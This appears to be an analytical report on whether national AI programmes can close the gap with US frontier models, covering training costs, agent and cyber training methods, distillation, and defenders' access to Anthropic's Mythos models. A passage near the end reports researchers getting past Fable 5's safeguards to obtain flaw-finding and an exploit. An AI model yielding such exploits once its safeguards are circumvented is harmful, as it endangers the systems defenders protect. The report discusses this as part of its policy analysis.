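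Chinese developers may also have saved money by training on the outputs of stronger American models. If so, their low training costs show how much it costs to follow the leading laboratories, which paid for part of the work. Other countries could use the same method, but how far it would take them depends on the skill being copied.

The evidence suggests that a good team with a few hundred million dollars can produce a model that trails the leading US systems by months on general tests. The evidence is much weaker for difficult agentic and cyber work, where the Chinese models trail further. It also does not show that more money would close the remaining gap, since the leaders can buy the same improvements.

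Some governments have chosen not to pursue frontier models. By 안's account, Japan's GENIAC programme awarded 33.9 billion yen (about 300 billion won) over its first three rounds, compared with 530 billion won for South Korea's older project up to 2027. At the Korean rental price, the Japanese money could have paid for a single training run larger than the one estimated for GPT-5, but the programme supported many developers and in 2026 turned to robotics and manufacturing data, where Japanese industry is strong. Taiwan has formally redefined its national model, TAIDE, as infrastructure for industry that is not meant to compete with frontier models.

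### Whether the frontier is speeding up

A follower's chance of catching up depends on the leader's speed as well as its own. The frontier may accelerate, partly because AI now does some of the work of building AI. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports, from the company's securities filing, that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. However, code is an input, and 45 times as much of it does not mean that models improve 45 times as fast. Programmers may have moved on to checking the code, or to work that was not worth doing before.

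In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings, so the level is uncertain, but an increase this large is probably real.

If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74 percent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. At 80 percent, it would be five times as fast. Most of the potential acceleration is therefore still to come, and it depends on whether AI can take over the last parts of the work. Experiments also need chips, which may limit progress however quickly AI can design the experiments.

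The most direct evidence of acceleration is the record of pretraining loss in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computing, predict a slowdown, because each further reduction normally requires more resources than the last.

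The record covers one company and one kind of text, and no one knows how much a lower loss improves agentic skill. It also does not show why OpenAI's loss was lower. If the company found a better training method, other developers may discover or copy it, but if it used far more computing, a smaller country cannot do the same.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. A few weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors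 was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed between them, or unless a "major factor" can leave the trend unchanged. An index can also miss acceleration if its tests saturate. The frontier probably did speed up in 2026. OpenAI's loss data and AISI's shorter doubling time for cyber tasks both suggest this, and they measure quite different things. How much of the speedup comes from AI-assisted research is unsettled.

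Other countries can use AI for research too, so faster research alone would not leave them behind. Upstage or Mistral, for example, can use a commercial American model or a Chinese open-weight one to write code. The leaders' advantage comes from using their best models months before anyone else can, and from having enough chips to run thousands of copies. A team with 1,000 chips has to choose between running AI researchers and training the model those researchers are developing.

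### How a fixed lag becomes a wider gap

Epoch AI's score for the leading model rose from 150.0 (GPT-5) in August 2025 to 158.2 (GPT-5.5) in April 2026, or about one point a month. At that rate, a model from a country six months behind would score roughly six points less than the leader's.

The table shows this gap over two years. In the first case, the frontier keeps gaining one point a month. In the other two, its monthly gain rises evenly from one point now to two after a year and three after two years. In one of these, the follower speeds up enough to stay exactly six months behind, and in the other it keeps gaining one point a month.

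| Months from now | Steady frontier, six-month lag | Faster frontier, six-month lag | Faster frontier, follower at old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| 12 | 6 points | 10.5 points | 12 points |
| 24 | 6 points | 16.5 points | 30 points |

In the middle case, the country raises its speed from one point a month to 2.5 in two years. It never falls further behind in time, but its gap in points almost triples. A follower that keeps its old speed is seven months behind after one year and 12 after two. The rates are illustrative, and real progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is also wider than the initial six-point gap.

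If the frontier sped up, a follower with the same lag would find a percentage target harder to meet. At the 58 points a month calculated earlier on CAISI's ability scale, a six-month lag is about 350 points. On tasks that the leader completes 80 percent of the time, a follower that far behind would get 44 percent of the leader's score. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same six-month lag would reduce that share to 8 percent.

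Those figures assume that evaluators keep replacing old tasks with harder ones. If they kept the original tasks, the leader would complete more than 99 percent of them after a year at the steady rate, and the follower about 97 percent. The follower would have passed a 95 percent target while remaining as far behind as before.

A country has to keep increasing its investment just to stay the same distance behind the frontier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the computing used in the largest American training runs grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5, or 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. To keep pace through computing alone, a programme with 4.7 trillion won in 2027 would need the equivalent of roughly 7.5 to 18 trillion in 2028. Reusing the first year's chips, better methods and cheaper computing would reduce the bill. South Korea is unusually well placed to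 pay it because its chip makers are booming. Stan reports that the 2027 budget creates a 162 trillion won fund, mostly from the extra tax revenue, and that supporting growth industries is one of its permitted uses. Most countries with a sovereign model have no comparable source of money.

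## How agent and cyber skills are trained, and what can be copied

In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Three months later its developer, Moonshot AI, had a version called K3.1 Pro that matched Claude Mythos 5 on harder networks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stages that follow the long first pass over general text. Sovereign models may therefore fall short in agentic and cyber work largely because of these later stages, which require other resources as well as chips.

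### From reading to acting

LG pretrained South Korea's K-EXAONE on 11 trillion tokens, according to its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot AI pretrained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion (*Kimi K2*, 2025). After pretraining, a model can continue a text about repairing a program but has not yet practiced repairing one.

*GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes the later stages of training a Chinese open-weight model. After most of pretraining, the team trained the model on longer documents, up to about 200,000 tokens, because an agent has to keep track of a long record of its own work. The material included about 10 million software problem reports, each paired with the change a programmer proposed in response.

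The model then imitated worked examples, which are records of an agent reading files, giving commands and reacting to the results. The team left mistakes in these records but did not train the model to reproduce them. The model therefore learned only how to correct the mistakes, which is useful on long tasks.

Imitation covers only the situations in the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a grader (usually a program) checks each result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt counts for

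A = r − r̄

where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward of all attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the two successes with a weight of 0.75 and discourages the six failures with a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight pass.

The attempts take place in an environment, a contained copy of a workplace with tools to act in it and a way to check the result. For software repair, the GLM-5 team used real projects with known faults. Some tests fail until the model repairs the fault, while others pass from the start and must still pass afterwards. The team built more than 10,000 such environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages, and thousands more for command-line work. For web research, it generated questions from a store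 of over two million pages and discarded any that a model without tools could answer even once in eight attempts.

Long runs are also hard to organise. The GLM-5 system handles more than 1,000 attempts at once, and some take far longer than others, so chips would sit idle if training waited for the slowest. The team therefore ran the attempts and the training on separate chips. It then had to discard attempts that began under too old a version of the model, and those that failed only because the simulated computer crashed.

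### Why practice is harder to buy than knowledge

A good textbook remains useful for training the next model, but a practice task stops being useful once the model always succeeds at it. A task that is too hard is no more useful, because the model rarely produces a success to learn from. If a model makes 32 attempts at each task, as the GLM-5 team had its model do for reasoning problems, and 10 percent of attempts succeed, about 97 percent of tasks will produce at least one success. That share falls to 28 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, and to 3 percent at a success rate of 0.1 percent.

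This gives the leaders an advantage in long tasks. A model that already completes some of them can improve by practising, while a weaker model uses most of its computing on attempts it learns nothing from. The weaker model's developer can break the tasks into easier parts or give credit for partial success, but somebody has to design those parts and check that the model can't get the credit by exploiting a loophole.

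K-EXAONE was trained in far fewer practice environments than GLM-5. LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* says that connecting a model to real tools is costly and slow, so the company created virtual ones. It used language models to generate the tools, the tasks and the conditions for passing, then filtered out unrealistic and unsolvable cases, which left hundreds of tasks. GLM-5, released a month later, had at least ten times as many environments for software repair alone, although by the usual rule of thumb its pretraining took only about 4.5 times as much computation. Some developers' tasks may be richer than others', but LG seems to have been further behind in practice tasks than in pretraining computation. LG lists mathematics, code, science and instruction following as its subjects for reinforcement learning, while tool use was part of other training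 stages.

LG's second model, K-EXAONE 2.0, shows what more work on agents achieved. The scores below come from the model's download page, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*. The last column divides K-EXAONE 2.0's score by that of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is itself well behind the US frontier.

| Test | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 92.2 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 97% |
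| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 83.8 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 95% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.4 | 68.2 | 80.6 | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 30.3 | 43.8 | 64.0 | 68% |
| τ³-Banking (bank customers) | 14.2 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 13.6 | 18.3 | 37.7 | 49% |

This is direct evidence about a sovereign model, though from its developer. Against a Chinese model, K-EXAONE 2.0 is near parity in mathematics and general knowledge and much further behind in agentic work. The last row is a warning against putting all of this down to agency, because Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions and has the widest gap in the table. Software repair improved by almost 19 points between the two models, though the second is also three times the size. Dealing with bank customers did not improve at all, so practice at one kind of agentic work does not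 automatically carry over to another. (On that test both Korean models beat China's GLM-5.1, which scored 11.5.)

A company with many business customers can also build practice tasks from the failures it sees in their work. A national developer with few users has to commission or invent such tasks. But a state has tax offices, hospitals and courts, whose procedures could become training environments that no foreign laboratory has. LG has already used data from public agencies to improve its model's Korean.

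Published reports give only partial guidance on how to train agents. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a study of how to train small agents, points out that the reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and others all describe synthetic data as central to agent training, but that the developers release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it. Training software is easier to get. Moonshot AI has released AgentENV, which runs large numbers of isolated practice computers, under a permissive licence, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A Korean or French team can already use it, but will have to supply the tasks.

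### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the simplest form, a developer gives the stronger model many tasks, records what it does and trains its own model to imitate the record.

A more powerful form lets the weaker model do the task itself while the stronger one, called the teacher, rates every token. The rating is

A = ln(p_teacher / p_student)

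where the two p's are the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the token the student chose. If the teacher gave it 60 percent and the student 20, the rating is about 1.1 and training makes that choice more likely. If the teacher gave it 5 percent and the student 50, the rating is −2.3. The student thus gets a correction at every token instead of one verdict at the end of a run, which is a great help on long tasks.

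This form requires the teacher's probabilities. The GLM-5 team had them because its teachers were earlier versions of its own model, which it used to restore skills that later training had weakened. A rival that buys answers from a closed American model usually sees only the text, so it can only imitate the answers. Anyone can get the probabilities from an open-weight teacher. A sovereign programme could in principle use Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, but its own model would need to divide text into the same tokens as Kimi, or the developer would have to translate between the two. K-EXAONE uses its own tokenizer, designed partly for Korean.

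The GLM-5 team also used American models to choose training problems, which did not require imitating them. For mathematics and science, it chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. The stronger models' success showed that a problem was sound and within reach. This is a cheap way to find good practice material, but only developers behind the leader can use it. The leading laboratory has no stronger model to test problems on, so it must pay experts or use trial and error.

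There is less evidence on how well imitation transfers long agentic skills. *LIMI* (2025) tests GLM-4.5 before and after further training by having it build a chat program in five stages. The original model could not fix an error in the third stage and ran out of time in the fourth, while the retrained model completed all five. But the researchers selected this case study, and the training may have brought out an ability that GLM-4.5 already had. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher*, which describes an earlier research agent, argues that reinforcement learning suits long tasks better than imitation because the model learns to adapt when its tools and surroundings change. That seems right, since a record of a teacher's successful run contains little about what to do after a mistake the teacher never made.

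### Did Kimi K3 learn from teachers that withheld hacking skills?

According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index at release, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5. That is 95 percent of the leader's score, but UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not take full control using any of the flaws in ExploitBench.

The Decoder's explanation starts from an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain many examples of programming and general agentic work but few exploits. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so they measured skills that an outsider could hardly have copied from the filtered answers.

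Results from the security firm Irregular are what we would expect if Kimi K3 had copied persistence but not exploit writing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model kept track of a long attack and recovered from failed approaches, which GLM-5.2 often could not do. But on the firm's hardest set of tasks, Kimi K3 made progress without any verified success.

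An ordinary lag would produce the same pattern, though. In May, publicly available American models could almost never take full control on ExploitBench either. The large advance came with Mythos Preview in April. In July, Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on general tests, which puts it level with the leading models of February or March, before that advance. A score of zero is therefore about what one would expect, whichever models it learned from.

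The timing also makes Fable an unlikely main cause. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot AI had only a few weeks to collect and use Fable's answers. The imbalance predates Fable, too. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, reached 99 percent of GPT-5's score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but 54 percent of its score on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. Moonshot AI could have learned from other guarded models before then, but that is a different accusation and harder to check.

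Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best available test of whether guarded teachers set a lasting limit on a model's cyber skills. It was made by further training the same model, and it matched Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests, which suggests that they do not. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing the weights, so the company must have had some, whatever its source.

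AISI's December result covers attacks on networks, where persistence matters a lot, but not writing exploits for a hardened browser. K3.1 Pro could still be weak at writing such exploits, and a run on ExploitBench would show whether it is. But if withheld material held Kimi K3 back in attacking networks, it delayed Moonshot AI by about three months.

### Starting from foreign weights

A country can skip most of this by downloading a finished model. At the Korean rental price used earlier, the computing for a pretraining run of GLM-5's size would cost about $15 million, which is not much for a government. The country saves more by not having to repeat the experiments and, above all, the model's practice in training environments. GLM-5 trained in more than 10,000 of these, and a developer that starts from its published weights gets the resulting skill without having to build them.

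A team that adapts a downloaded model does not gain the ability to produce the next version. A team that had spent the autumn adapting Kimi K3 would have had to decide in November whether to start again from K3.1 Pro. Further training can also weaken skills the model already had, as when Thomson Reuters made its Qwen model better at legal work but slightly worse at programming. The GLM-5 team's method of using earlier versions of the model as teachers helps remedy this kind of loss, and it works with downloaded weights.

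South Korea ruled out the shortcut by requiring the five teams in its national AI foundation model race to train their models from scratch. The teams presented their models at the end of December 2025, and some were soon accused of using other developers' code and encoders. Naver Cloud was eliminated under the rule on 15 January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the rule also requires licensing that leaves the state free to control the model without outside restrictions.

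Naver's borrowed video and audio encoders had no such restrictions, so the company failed only because of the weights. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not apply for the vacant place.

The rule is a sensible test of whether Korean engineers can build a model, but it makes it harder to produce the most capable one because teams cannot reuse even one component of an existing model. It also does not fully prevent dependence on foreign models, since a model can start from random weights and still learn most of its agentic behaviour from a foreign model's recorded answers. The ministry's requirement that teams use their own data might rule this out, but such training is much harder to detect in a finished model than a copied encoder.

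Reusing a country's own weights raises no such problem. LG made K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging the first K-EXAONE to more than three times its size and training it further. The Korean rule therefore becomes less of a burden with each generation, as long as the same team stays in the programme.

A country that lets teams build on existing weights still has to check the licence. According to the third-party research notes *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI released six engineering tools, including the practice system, under permissive licences, but put the weights under a more restrictive one. Those weights might fail the Korean licence condition even if the ministry stopped requiring teams to train from scratch.

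### Better harnesses and narrower models

The easiest shortcut is to improve the software around a model, known as the harness. The GLM-5 team noticed that its model became much less accurate when the record of its work exceeded about 100,000 tokens, so the team changed the harness to keep only the five most recent tool results in view. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the score rose from 55.3 to 62.0 percent with no further training. By the odds formula used earlier, this gain equals roughly 50 points on CAISI's ability scale, or a little under a month of frontier progress. K-EXAONE similarly uses copies of the model to summarise web pages and compress the record of earlier steps. Good techniques of this kind spread quickly, so they don't give any developer a lasting lead.

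A harness closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Even when both gain equally, the difference between their scores can shrink. For example, if a new harness multiplies every model's odds of success by four, a leader that had six times the follower's odds still does, but their success rates may be fewer percentage points apart.

| Tasks | Leader | Follower | Leader with harness | Follower with harness | Change in score ratio |
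|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 97% | 86% | 67% to 88% |
| Hard | 20% | 4% | 50% | 14% | 20% to 29% |

Neither model has gained on the other, but on the easy tasks the follower appears to have nearly caught up. On the hard tasks, the ratio of its score to the leader's improves a little, while the gap between their scores more than doubles, from 16 points to 36. An experiment in which a harness brings weak and strong models to similar scores is therefore convincing only if the tasks are hard enough to leave the stronger model room to improve. Ho describes this problem with Mythos Preview, which scored close to GPT-5.5 on nearly saturated cyber tests although it was much better at developing exploits.

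Real harnesses may not help all models equally. A feature that shortens the record should most help models that handle long records badly, which favours followers. A larger token budget favours the leaders, at least on long attacks. On easy work the first effect may well be larger, and that could be enough for a ministry that wants routine checks of its own code. On long attacks, the evidence suggests that the leaders gain more.

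Some harnesses also make a system dependent on US models again. Barczentewicz uses the best available model to assign tasks to cheaper ones, such as GLM-5.2, and check their work. This saves money, but if the best model is American, a cut-off removes the most capable part of the system.

Narrow specialisation has worked better in fields that the large laboratories neglect or restrict. Thomson Reuters came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests weighted towards legal work, and Mistral Large 4 did well at defensive security tasks, some of which its American rivals refused. Defensive work also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can check that a repaired flaw no longer causes a crash and that the rest of the software still works. But K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after its developer had removed hacking data, which suggests that much of a model's cyber ability comes from general agentic skill.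 A specialised security model built on a weak agent may therefore do poorly on tasks longer than a single repair.

### How close copying can bring a follower

Distillation, foreign weights and borrowed harness designs all start from something another developer has already released, so they reproduce capabilities that were at the frontier months earlier. The delay can be estimated for cyber capability. When Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the model was at the level of an American model from June, five months earlier. Moonshot AI had taken about three months to get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. A country that downloaded the weights and spent as long on its own training would finish in February 2027. If that training did not improve the model's cyber skills, the country would then be eight months behind.

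If the country did as well as Moonshot AI, it would be closer to the frontier. On AISI's ranges, Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and K3.1 Pro at about the level of Mythos 5, from June. Moonshot AI therefore made about four months of frontier progress in three months. The same gain would leave the country four months behind in February, and if it kept gaining one month in every three, it would need another year to catch up. This estimate rests on two comparisons of about ten attempts each, and it assumes that the frontier does not speed up.

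Even slow progress toward the leading systems would come from the country's own environments, graders and long training runs, the work that the shortcuts were meant to avoid, rather than from copying. Moonshot AI reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, so a follower can catch up on a particular kind of agentic work. To do this, Moonshot trained the model across hundreds of fields, with a research staff and chip supply that no sovereign programme outside the United States and China has yet matched.

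## Access and use: what a remaining gap costs defenders

Even a country that follows the leading laboratories closely would probably stay some months behind them in cyber capability. How much that gap harms the people who protect its hospitals, banks and ministries depends on what the best models can do that slightly older ones cannot. Events in 2026 provide some evidence, because most countries had to wait months for the strongest model.

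### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it off general sale. Its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 outside partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got the model. The company set aside up to $100 million in free use.

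European authorities had almost no access to Claude Mythos. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies, and only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, though it could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AISI published its own test results within a week. The Decoder attributes the difference to expertise rather than regulation. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models, while the EU's AI Office had struggled to hire.

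On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It did not publish the list, but the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names 14 of the countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were also to get access. The United Arab Emirates, which has its own sovereign AI programme, is not among the countries named, though the newspaper's list may be incomplete.

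### The June order

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give either version to any foreign national without a licence. The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a fear that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties.

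Export control experts doubted that the department had this power, since customers use such models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access. Anthropic complied within hours anyway. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. The department can bring the restrictions back if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions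 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Some foreign defenders waited much longer than 18 days. Constantin (2026) found in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the American firms Cisco and Dragos had kept Mythos Preview throughout, while ENISA had lost access. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

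Since October, security teams have applied for one of three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company and the US government jointly review each applicant for the highest level. Anthropic considers whether an applicant's own government could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or the police. It can narrow or withdraw access later.

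### What defenders found

By late May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The table combines results from that update, Ho's review for Epoch AI and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*.

| Defender | Models | Result | Comparison |
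|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Mythos Preview | 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 | More than ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148 |
| Cloudflare | Mythos Preview | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious | Fewer false alarms than human testers, in its team's view |
| Palo Alto Networks | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5-Cyber | 75 bugs | Usually 5 to 10 a month |
| Microsoft | Several large and small models | 16 new flaws in Windows networking and login software | None given |
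| curl, a data transfer tool | Mythos Preview | 1 minor flaw | Several AI scanners had already checked the code |

None of these is a controlled experiment, which would search the same code with an old and a new model at the same cost. The partners received free use of the model and put unusual effort into the search. Several of them sell security products, and Anthropic sells the model. Palo Alto Networks' figure doesn't separate one model's findings from another's. The curl result is the least likely to be biased in Anthropic's favor, because it comes from a maintainer who was openly unimpressed, but it covers only one project.

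Ho found the same problem in public records. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public exceeded its 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. That could reflect a better model or more money spent looking for flaws, so Ho concludes that the practical gain in finding them is unclear. The evidence for better exploitation is stronger because it comes from benchmarks, though the 90 percent confidence interval for the seven-month lead over the earlier trend is 3 to 13 months.

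Defenders also benefit from a model that can write working exploits. They can use it to prove that a suspected flaw is real and to show that several minor flaws add up to a serious one. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported the second benefit. Sources disagree about how well Mythos Preview confirms suspected flaws. Ho credits it with fewer false alarms, while the security company XBOW found in its own tests that it was worse at validating exploits than at reading code. Palo Alto Networks saw a false alarm rate of about 30 percent across the models it used, though the rate fell after the company gave the models more information about its products.

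### How much an older model could have done

A model six months behind Mythos Preview would have dated from October 2025. Judging by Mozilla's figures, it would probably have missed most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox. Opus 4.6, only two months older than Mythos Preview, found fewer than about 27 flaws in Firefox 148. But Mozilla used Mythos Preview on a different release and may have worked harder on that second search. The figures could also understate the difference between the models, if the first search had already removed the easy flaws.

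Other evidence favours the older models. Earlier tools had left almost nothing for Mythos Preview to find in curl. Ho also mentions a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That is limited evidence, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several flaws and write an exploit for one of them. Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model the company tried could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic wanted the ban lifted, so it had a reason to present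 Amazon's findings as ordinary. Still, the result is plausible for simple flaws like these, which make up much of a defender's daily work.

The shortage of people to fix flaws also reduces the advantage of the best model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. By late May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about only about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been fixed, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

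Suppose an older model had reported only a quarter as many serious flaws, with the same accuracy. That would still be about 1,550, nearly three times as many as Anthropic had managed to pass on, so the maintainers might have fixed just as many in those first weeks. A less accurate model, however, would have taken up more of the reviewers' already scarce time. An attacker with a better model could also still find the flaws the older one missed.

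By contrast, companies used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. That count includes minor flaws, so it is not directly comparable with the 75. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to repair their own code at once, while open-source projects depend on volunteers. A ministry with a weaker model and enough engineers might therefore be safer than one with Mythos and a long backlog of unfixed flaws.

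I expect a model six months behind would handle most routine code review and simpler repairs. It would probably miss many subtle flaws and fail to connect minor ones into a serious attack. No published comparison is good enough to support a percentage estimate, and none of these reports involves a sovereign model. The nearest case is Orange Cyberdefense's planned test of Mistral Large 4, which had not yet produced results.

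### Is a model close to the frontier good enough?

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should pay for an all-out race if the gap is only a few percentage points. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), she recommends smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. Supporters of sovereign AI argue that a domestic model is insurance. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

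Wachter's condition holds for many uses but not for attacking networks or writing exploits, where the difference has often been far larger than a few points. The insurance argument is sound in principle, but the June order is a poor example of it. A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, which scored only four points lower on the Artificial Analysis index. South Korea's Solar Open2 scored 25 points below Fable 5 in August. A sovereign model would have been the better fallback only if Washington had also cut off the older American models and the customer had been unwilling to use a Chinese model.

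A wider cut-off is plausible. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, so switching to another American supplier would not have given a foreign defender the newest model. But a country can guard against losing every American model for much less money than it would need to match the best one.

The opposing argument is that security is a contest, so a model good enough for office work may not be good enough to defend against an attacker with a better one. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called the most capable models "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare."

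A lag can give attackers much more time to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that maintainers need two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds. Suppose an attacker has the newest model, the defender's model is six months behind, and only the newest model can find a certain flaw. The defender waits about 26 weeks for a model that can find the flaw, then needs two more to fix it. The attacker therefore has about 28 weeks to exploit it, compared with two if both sides had the newest model from the start.

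Few attackers have the newest model. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest cyber models or put guardrails on them, so criminals rely on stolen access, partial ways around the guardrails, or models they can download. Some states have better access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the US National Security Agency uses Mythos in operations against adversaries. Nobody outside China knows what Chinese laboratories have built but not released.

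Protection against ordinary criminals therefore depends most on how a defender's model compares with the best model anyone can download. Since November, the downloadable models have included Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. A defender who relies on a sovereign model that is weaker than Kimi at cyber tasks is behind every attacker who downloads Kimi, even if the sovereign model scores close to the frontier on a general index.

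The restricted release gave some defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights about seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the first Glasswing partners had about that long to repair their software before anyone could download a model with comparable ability to attack networks. ENISA had about two months with Mythos 5, and countries without access had no head start.

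### Negotiated access alongside a national model

A government can also negotiate for American models while it builds or hosts its own. ChinaTechNews' *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) describes European allies doing both. By November, NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. If OpenAI counts tokens as AISI does, that would be enough for about 3,000 full-length attempts a month at one of AISI's simulated attacks.

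Late access to the leader's model can still be better than using a follower's. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a defender who gets each new model three months late can complete tasks at least 64 percent as long as the leader's, compared with 41 percent for a defender using a model six months behind. ENISA's three-month wait is only one case, though, and the next negotiation could go faster or fail.

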